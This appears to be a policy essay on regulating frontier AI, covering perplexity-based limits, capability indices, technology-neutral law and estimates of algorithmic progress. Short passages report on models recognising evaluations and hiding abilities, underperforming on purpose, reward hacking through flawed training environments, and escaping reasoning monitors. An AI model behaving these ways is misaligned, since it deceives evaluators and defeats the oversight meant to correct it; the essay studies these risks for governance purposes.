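loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is about 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

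OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

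Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is only 4, even though it predicted the word no better. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warned that a simple per-token comparison would make Anthropic's models appear much closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. Scoring models per character on the same test texts would remove most of the difference.

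### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use perplexity as a common measure and base shared safety standards on it. Companies would promise not to cross "common limits", set partly by perplexity, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

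The measure has several advantages over ordinary tests. It summarises many abilities in one number, and models do not reach the maximum score as quickly as they do on many benchmarks. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky. It is also directly relevant to monitoring, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

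Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. This supports Hooker's point about prediction, even though log-perplexity is much closer to capability than compute is. The matter is also urgent, because OpenAI may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. From there, at the faster rate, the company would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and reach the bottom of it in four.

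That extrapolation rests on little evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but points to a different weakness, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable through post-training and reasoning.

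### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) praises loss as a research tool but gives three reasons why it would be a poor limit.

His first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows figures from Kaplan's post, as Jiqizhixin reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The loss figures are comparable only within each company.

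| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Training compute similarly ranks GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

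Anthropic's newer figures support Pachocki more. Jiqizhixin gives the loss and capability of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that two neighbours swap places. Loss seems to track capability well when a company is improving its pretraining and applies similar post-training to each model. It tracks capability badly when most of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely on reinforcement learning.

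Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training.

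Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company would lose little by raising it. Compute is harder to manipulate, since using less of it usually weakens the model.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could evade a perplexity limit: building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but subtler ones would require experts to inspect the training data and code. If a company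 had good technical reasons for changing its training goal, it might be unclear whether the change counted as cheating. Manheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. Kaplan links some recent incidents to flawed environments. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same post-training process, those with larger base models misbehaved less. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, and a comparison of four models from one company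 cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections and still support a limit. They think post-training alone might turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, so the limit would have to be one rule among several. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that whoever abandoned the limit first could then advance very quickly. But they think even a temporary delay would provide more time, and an independent body could improve the standard as problems appeared.

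Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure a model's capability after all training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators. They could test internal models before public release, and a pause of some days before a company uses a new model for its own research would give them time.

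### Composite scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on a single scale. It uses a method similar to the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A statistical program finds the values that best fit all the known results. When a model's capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D), the formula predicts a score of 50 per cent. If s × (C − D) rises to 1, the predicted score is 73 per cent, and at 2 it is 88 per cent. But going from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. Strong models therefore get almost the same scores on easy benchmarks, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to tell them apart.

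Unlike pretraining loss, the index includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Kaplan points out that a company could lower its score on purpose only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

The index is not precise enough for a legal threshold. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A threshold of 155 would fall inside that interval, and Google could reasonably dispute which side its model was on. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *General capability*, a forum post on ways of measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.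 Regulators can use such a scale to rank models, but a rule about models "10 points more capable" would depend on Epoch AI's statistical choices.

Like compute, the index is a proxy for danger, though a closer one. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses or computer networks. A regulator could use the index to choose models for closer study, but would still need a separate test for each danger.

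### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when tested as it does in use. It may not do so if it can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in use.

In Anthropic's audit, Fable 5.2, the largest of the four models, scored best for behaviour but also showed the most evaluation awareness. Its score could mean that it was better behaved, that it was better at recognising the audit, or both. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase as perplexity falls. If so, behavioural tests will become less reliable for the models that regulators most need to examine.

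Hidden abilities are somewhat easier to investigate than hidden intentions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had concealed, and the same method could help with a model that underperforms on purpose. This requires access to the weights, computing power and skilled staff, so it would be more practical for a few frontier models than for every model on the market. Recognition is only part of the measurement problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure, and these are among the abilities Kaplan wants a limit to track.

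## The case for technology-neutral law, and how technology-specific statutes have aged

Company triggers and capability tests both avoid naming a training method that may soon go out of date. Long before AI, lawyers debated whether laws should name specific technologies, under the term "technology neutrality". A technology-neutral law states a purpose, a kind of conduct or an effect, while a technology-specific law names the technology it covers. Legislators tend to prefer neutrality, but legal scholars who have studied the idea are less sure, and the history of older statutes offers evidence for both sides.

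### Several meanings of neutrality

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) treats technology neutrality as a policy slogan about information and communications technology (ICT) whose meaning needs to be analyzed. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) likewise finds that the principle's supporters use the term in different senses.

Sometimes neutrality is only a matter of wording. The US Copyright Act of 1976, for example, covers works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Neutrality can also mean that a law should not favour one product over a rival that works equally well, or that people should have the same protection online as offline. Orin Kerr, a law professor, defended the last of these for the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the US government, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Most ambitiously, it can mean that a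 law will keep working without amendment when the technology changes.

These aims can conflict. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, notes that unsolicited faxes and unsolicited emails impose different costs, so a law that treats them fairly may have to name them and restrict faxes more tightly. Equal treatment online and offline also carries over any faults in the offline rule, which is why the defence lawyer Rick Horowitz objected to Kerr's approach. Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, argues that neutral copyright law requires courts to rebalance existing rights as circumstances change, not just extend them to each new device.

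### How laws fall out of step

Bennett Moses describes four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change:

- A new technology may need a law of its own, as cars needed traffic rules.
- It may be unclear how an existing law applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, "mother" meant one person. Afterwards it could mean the woman who provided the egg or the woman who gave birth.
- A law may cover too much or too little. American courts once limited railways' liability for injured workers, partly on the theory that the workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers undermined that theory, yet in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars in the United States had train brakes. Congress required safety equipment in 1893.
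- A law may become obsolete. The Radio Act of 1927 dealt with interference at a time when stations could avoid it only by using separate frequencies. Engineers have known how to share frequencies since the 1940s.

She doubts that careful wording can prevent all of this, and uses car brakes as an example. A law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes favours one product, so the legislature could instead require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. This performance standard is fair to every existing kind of brake, but it would be unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislature could keep moving to more general goals until it reached "all must act so as to preserve human life", which no invention would make obsolete but which is too general for a car manufacturer to work out what to build.

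AI rules fit on a similar ladder. "Trained with more than 10^26 operations" is near the bottom, "able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software" is higher up, and "must not cause a catastrophe" is at the top. Each is harder to check in advance than the one below it, and a developer may learn that it has broken the top rule only after the harm is done.

Bennett Moses advises legislatures to write laws as generally as they can while still telling people what to do, and to let an expert agency fill in the details, because an agency can usually change its rules faster than a legislature can. Courts can help by interpreting laws according to their purpose. On this view, good drafting alone cannot make law technology-neutral, because neutrality is a property of the whole legal system, including the bodies that keep it up to date. Part of her solution has since weakened in the United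 States, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

### The defence of specific rules

In a 2010 article on government surveillance in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, law professor Paul Ohm argues for laws that name the technology they cover. He answers three arguments for technology-neutral laws. The first is that they treat similar technologies consistently, but Ohm thinks consistency is a mistake when a new technology threatens privacy in a new way. The second is that specific laws leave gaps. Ohm replies that neutral laws fill those gaps by covering too much. The third is that Congress is too slow to keep up with technology. He replies that neutral surveillance laws solve this by removing Congress from the decision, which leaves the executive branch unchecked.

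His most original argument is that a technology-specific law works as a "technology sunset". It stops fitting when the technology changes, which is when legislators ought to look at it again, whereas some laws expire on a date the legislature picked years earlier.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) shows how this can work. Under the usual reading, the National Security Agency (NSA) could monitor a foreigner abroad with almost no legal hurdles if the messages travelled by satellite, but faced significant hurdles if they travelled by fibre-optic cable. Officials who wanted to remove the distinction had to ask Congress, which they did repeatedly from 2006. Congress debated the change and passed a temporary law in 2007 and a lasting one in 2008. But the example also exposes a weakness in Ohm's argument, which is that a technology sunset can't restrain officials who ignore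 the law. From late 2001, the Bush administration had wiretapped some international communications without following FISA.

Ohm also gives the example of pen registers, devices that record whom someone contacts but not what they say. The 1986 definition covered numbers dialled on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress replaced it with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". This brought internet traffic under the law, but it also put much more revealing information under a rule that Congress wrote for phone numbers. TeachPrivacy, a website on privacy law, points out that a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers online, can show every website a person visits.

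Specific rules are also easier to follow. If a law requires a certain component, a company knows what to install. Under a performance standard, it may have to guess which technology will pass, and *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that this is hardest for small firms. Some regulators therefore state the result they want and list examples of technologies that achieve it. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as companies may also meet the standard in other ways.

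### Greenberg's doubts about neutral copyright law

US copyright law has had neutral default rules since 1976, yet Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, observes that it has needed countless revisions. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises the four problems that Greenberg identifies:

- Legislators who extend a law to future inventions cannot predict what that will cost inventors and the public.
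- The boundary of a neutral law is unclear, and Congress may leave it unclear for longer because it assumes the law needs no updating.
- Results depend on how judges look at a technology. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found them liable on different grounds because their designs differed.
- A law that treats new technology like old technology may protect established businesses from new competitors, so its neutrality is partly a pretence.

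Greenberg recommends combining technology-specific and technology-neutral law, an approach he calls technological discrimination. Congress would list categories of known technology and use neutral wording within each. Courts and an agency would decide whether an invention belonged to a category. If an invention fit none of them, its maker would usually pay copyright owners a fee set by the agency, and the owners could not block the invention.

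Linford agrees with much of this account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution. Each category would have its own unclear boundary, so there would be more boundaries to argue about in court. Copyright owners might also have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had any rights. He thinks courts could get much of the benefit under existing law by ordering payment more often, instead of banning a useful technology or imposing no liability.

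Both criticisms apply to AI. Somebody would have to classify each new design against a list of regulated model types, and developers would dispute borderline cases. But a regulator doesn't have to wait for new legislation if it can add models to the list itself, as the European Commission can with models below its compute threshold.

### Email older than 180 days

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is probably the best-known example of a technology law that has aged badly. One part of it, the Stored Communications Act, set rules for how police could get messages held by communications companies. Police needed a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, for an unopened email up to 180 days old, but they could get an older one with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get.

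The 180-day threshold was based on how email worked at the time. Storage was expensive, and people dialled in and downloaded their messages to their own computers. A message still on the provider's server after six months looked abandoned. Storage then became so cheap that in 2004 Google offered a free gigabyte with every Gmail account, and people began to leave years of private email with their providers. As a result, the unchanged law allowed the police to read far more without a warrant.

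In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had used a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant, to obtain about 27,000 of a supplement seller's emails. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a provider, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain such email without a warrant. The prosecution could still use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. Ohm pointed out in *Electronic Surveillance Law and the Intra-Agency Separation of Powers* that police in the rest of the country could carry on as before. Large providers responded by demanding warrants everywhere, so much of the practical change came from companies.

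Congress still hasn't fixed the clause. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a warrant requirement in 2016, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. According to *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (Brookings, 2026), the drafters expected the Act to need updating after a decade or perhaps two, and members have introduced bills to modernise it in every Congress for the past 15 years. A piece in Lawfare recommends replacing the old rules with a single warrant requirement for all content.

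This history counts against the technology sunset. FISA's distinction between cable and satellite hindered powerful agencies, so they asked Congress to remove it. The 180-day rule became more useful to investigators as it aged, and the people who lost protection had less influence. A technology-specific law gets updated when its failure hurts someone who can persuade the legislature to act. When a compute threshold stops covering the most capable models, their developers escape a duty and have little reason to complain.

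Courts are a slow substitute for legislation. Brookings lists four Supreme Court cases on searches with new technology, in which the rulings came from almost five to more than nine years after the searches. In a fifth case, the police obtained the warrant in 2019, but the Court was not due to hear the case until April 2026. By then, the provider had changed the service so much that it could no longer answer such warrants in the same way.

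Reformers still favor technology-neutral law. The 1986 Act also divided communications into types. Under the Wiretap Act, a defendant can ask a court to exclude an illegally recorded phone call but not an illegally intercepted email. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) proposes removing that difference as part of a more technology-neutral set of rules.

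### Music that passed through a computer

In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital audio tape because each copy sounded as good as the original. As a compromise, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital audio recorders to pay a royalty and build in a system that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies. In return, consumers could record music for private use without being sued.

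The compromise depended on narrow definitions. The Act covered a recorder only if its recording function was designed or marketed mainly for making private copies of a "digital musical recording". That term meant an object, such as a disc or tape, that contained only sounds and material incidental to them, and no computer programs. The drafters assumed that people would copy music from one specialised object to another on a specialised machine.

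In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. Users copied songs from a CD to a computer and then to the Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America sued because the Rio lacked the copy controls required by the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Diamond. A hard drive contains programs as well as songs, so it was not a "digital musical recording", and a device that copied from it fell outside the Act. The computer was not covered either, because recording music was not its main purpose. The association objected that anyone could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer, and the court accepted that the wording had this effect.

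As Bennett Moses notes, the Act has failed to compensate copyright owners for the vast amount of digital copying that came later. But better drafting might not have prevented this. Diamond argued that the exclusion of computers was part of the bargain between the industries involved, and without it there might have been no Act. Whether the Act failed also depends on which purpose it is judged by. The court thought that moving one's own music to a portable player was the kind of personal use the Act was meant to protect.

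### From video cassettes to streaming

In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented from his local video shop. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which restricts what a business may disclose about its customers' viewing if it rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

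If the Act had covered only "video cassette tapes", it would have had almost nothing to regulate by about 2010, but the words that follow that phrase kept it applicable. When viewers sued the streaming service Hulu for sharing their data, the company argued that the law covered only physical objects. A federal court in California rejected this argument in 2012, concluding that Congress had wanted to protect information about what people watch, whatever the medium. Hulu later won the case on other grounds, but suits against websites that show video have continued.

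Other parts of the Act did not last as well. The original text required the customer's written consent at the time of each disclosure, which made sense at a shop counter but was awkward for an online service whose users wanted to share what they watched automatically. In a law signed in January 2013, Congress amended the clause to allow consent over the internet and up to two years in advance. Although the Act's open wording settled which media it covers, courts have disagreed about who counts as a customer and whether a device's identification number reveals a person's identity.

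### The cost of "without authorization"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Its definition of a computer lists several kinds of device and then includes any "other high speed data processing device" that does logic, arithmetic or storage. Ohm's Texas Law Review article cites an appeals court that read this definition to cover every mobile phone, every iPod and the wireless equipment in a coffee shop.

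Congress has not had to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover smartphones or cloud computing, which is the benefit that supporters of neutrality promise. But it wrote the Act's main provisions in the mid-1980s, when most computers were closed systems and outsiders needed an account to get in, so it was usually clear who had permission. Today most people spend the day using computers that belong to someone else, under terms of service that few of them read. If breaking those terms makes access unauthorised, a great many people have committed a crime. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether it does.

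The Supreme Court took up part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant, caught in an FBI sting, had used his patrol-car computer to look up a licence plate for about $5,000. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, so a bad motive alone is not enough. The majority warned that the government's reading could make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

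That answer came 35 years after Congress adopted the wording, and it was incomplete. The Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put information off limits, or whether a contract or written policy can too. Neutral wording spared Congress from amending the law, but users, security researchers and employees bore the risk of not knowing what it prohibited. Such uncertainty does more harm in a criminal law than in a duty to publish a report.

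### How the EU defined AI

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that is developed with techniques listed in an annex and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex listed machine learning, including deep learning; approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list without a new law.

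This definition named specific techniques, but it was so broad that ordinary statistical software could have qualified. In December 2022 the member state governments, acting in the Council, agreed to drop the annex and refer only to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament preferred a definition close to the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The final text of 2024 largely followed the Parliament's approach, and covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

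The final definition should cope better with new techniques, but it now relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software such as spreadsheets, which also produce outputs from inputs. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines to explain the difference, with examples of basic data processing and simple prediction methods that it considers outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the definition covers. In a sense, the guidelines bring back the list of techniques, in a document that the Commission can revise more easily.

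The largest problem with the draft was that its main duties depended on a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. Removing the annex did not solve this. The drafters had assumed that each system has a fairly definite purpose, but a model that can write, program and give medical advice does not. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would easily have met the 2021 definition, because the annex listed deep learning, but it fit poorly with duties based on intended purpose. The Council had begun to work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. To decide which of these pose systemic risk, the negotiators chose a presumption based on 10^25 training operations. This rule depends on a measure of one technique's scale, even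 though the negotiators had removed the list of techniques from the definition of AI.

### What a handful of cases can support

The 180-day rule names no technology, so a drafter searching the Act for technical terms would have missed it, yet few clauses have aged worse. The rule used the number of days as a proxy for abandonment. A compute threshold similarly uses a count of operations as a proxy for capability. Besides checking that a rule's wording is neutral, one has to ask what its numbers and categories stand for, and whether cheaper or better technology could make them unreliable proxies.

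The video law suggests that a rule lasts longer when courts can tell what it protects. The word "similar" was useful because the court could see that Congress cared about viewing habits rather than tape. Transformer's idea of also covering models as capable as those above a compute threshold might be similarly flexible, but judges would find it harder to recognise a dangerous capability than a film.

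The cases also support examining a law clause by clause. The video law's coverage outlasted its consent procedure, and the hacking law's term "computer" has caused much less trouble than its term "authorization". The EU replaced a definition but still had to create new duties for systems the old definition already covered.

These conclusions are tentative. The six laws are well known partly because something went wrong with them or a court rescued them, and people litigate mostly where the wording is in doubt. A list like this would probably miss a specific law that Congress amended on time, or a neutral one that nobody argued about. The cases also differ in more than wording. The video law lets customers claim at least $2,500 each, which gives lawyers a strong reason to test its reach, and that may have kept it in use as much as the word "similar" did. The EU's definition has applied only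 since February 2025, far too short a time to call it durable.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The 1992 recording law shows that specific wording can fail within a decade, and the hacking law shows that neutral wording can stay in force for 35 years without settling what it forbids. These cases cannot show how often either happens. Finding that out would require tracking each clause of every technology statute that a legislature passed in a given period, including the forgotten ones.

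## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The 180-day email rule went wrong because storage became cheap. Compute thresholds face a similar problem because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. How long a threshold lasts depends on how fast the required compute falls, and the published estimates that Barnett collected range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Some of that spread is uncertainty, but much of it comes from researchers using "algorithmic progress" to refer to different measurements.

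### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have caused and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain. But the remainder also includes the effects of anything else the researchers left out, such as better data or longer reasoning at inference.

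The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10^25, the gain is 3.

For some time the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. An earlier study of image recognition found a similar rate, with compute halving every nine months.

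A known weakness of this approach is that compute budgets and methods both improved steadily over those years, which makes it hard to tell statistically which of them caused the gains. One critic, Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could cut the total gain since 2012, about 22,000-fold, by about a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the annual factor only from about 2.5 to 2.0.

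### Estimates based on test scores

Low loss is not what regulators worry about, so later work has tried to hold capability fixed instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks, with the method that now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

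Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method. Ho and colleagues found three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

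That result depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The annual factor is about 4 with the k from Llama 2 and about 20 with the k from Llama 3.1. When statistical error is included as well, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The factor of 6 comes from the most capable models at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the most efficient models, those with the highest b, they got a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The second figure probably matters more to a regulator, because the most efficient developers will be the first to build a dangerous model below a compute threshold.

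GPT-5 shows how the higher estimates arise. It came out about half a year after GPT-4.5 and scores 2.65 on this scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, although its final training run probably used less compute. By the formula, matching GPT-5 with GPT-4.5's methods would have taken at least 28 times (e^(0.56/0.168)) as much compute as GPT-4.5 used. But GPT-5 was tested with extended reasoning, which GPT-4.5 does not do. Part of the 28-fold difference therefore comes from moving computation from training to inference, which the formula counts as an improvement in methods.

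*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure based on the falling cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and the remaining factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, to better methods. However, this figure measures the cost of using models, which a developer could lower by training a small model for longer, and that raises training compute.

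The table converts the main estimates to annual factors. The last row describes small training runs only.

| Source | What is held fixed | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Score across benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Score across benchmarks | 9 | 3–40 |
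| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Science score, by running cost | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Forethought (discussed below) | Loss, at 10^18 operations, 2017–2025 | 1.9 | not given |

Estimates of algorithmic progress now depend more than they used to on whether they measure loss or capability. According to METR's analysis, as reported by Jiqizhixin, improvement in OpenAI's loss has sped up much more since early 2026 than improvement in its capability scores. A single number for algorithmic progress in 2026 therefore can't reflect both trends.

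### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it false for the methods that mattered most.

The researchers first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Because their effects overlapped, the measured total gain over the older design was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding improvements from other published work still left the total gain for small models below 100-fold.

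The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

In an invented example, a new method needs only C^0.9 operations to match what an old one does with C. If the old method needs 10^16 operations, the new one saves a factor of 10^1.6, or about 40. If the old method needs 10^26, the saving is a factor of 10^2.6, or about 400. So if companies build larger models every year, a researcher who compares each year's largest model with the old method will record steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody invents anything else.

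Gundlach and colleagues think much of the historical record looks like this. They could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

However, their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 1,700 times as many for each token, so all their conclusions about large models are extrapolation. Other researchers outside the companies have the same difficulty. The experiments in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* were limited to algorithms the researchers could afford to test, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model. That design is now standard in frontier models, and Forethought's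 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage also grows with scale.

Forethought, a research organisation, used figures from the Gundlach paper to calculate how fast efficiency improves if compute stays constant. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, it doubled about every 13 months, a factor of 1.9 a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer.

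This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to cap training runs. The MIRI draft treaty proposed restricting research because it assumed that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three each year even under a cap. Forethought argues that if most gains need ever-larger runs, a cap would hold for longer and governments would have less need to police research. But the finding is bad news for plans that let compute grow and try to slow research instead, because large runs make a good method obvious. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin today, so trying to keep transformers undiscovered would be hopeless.

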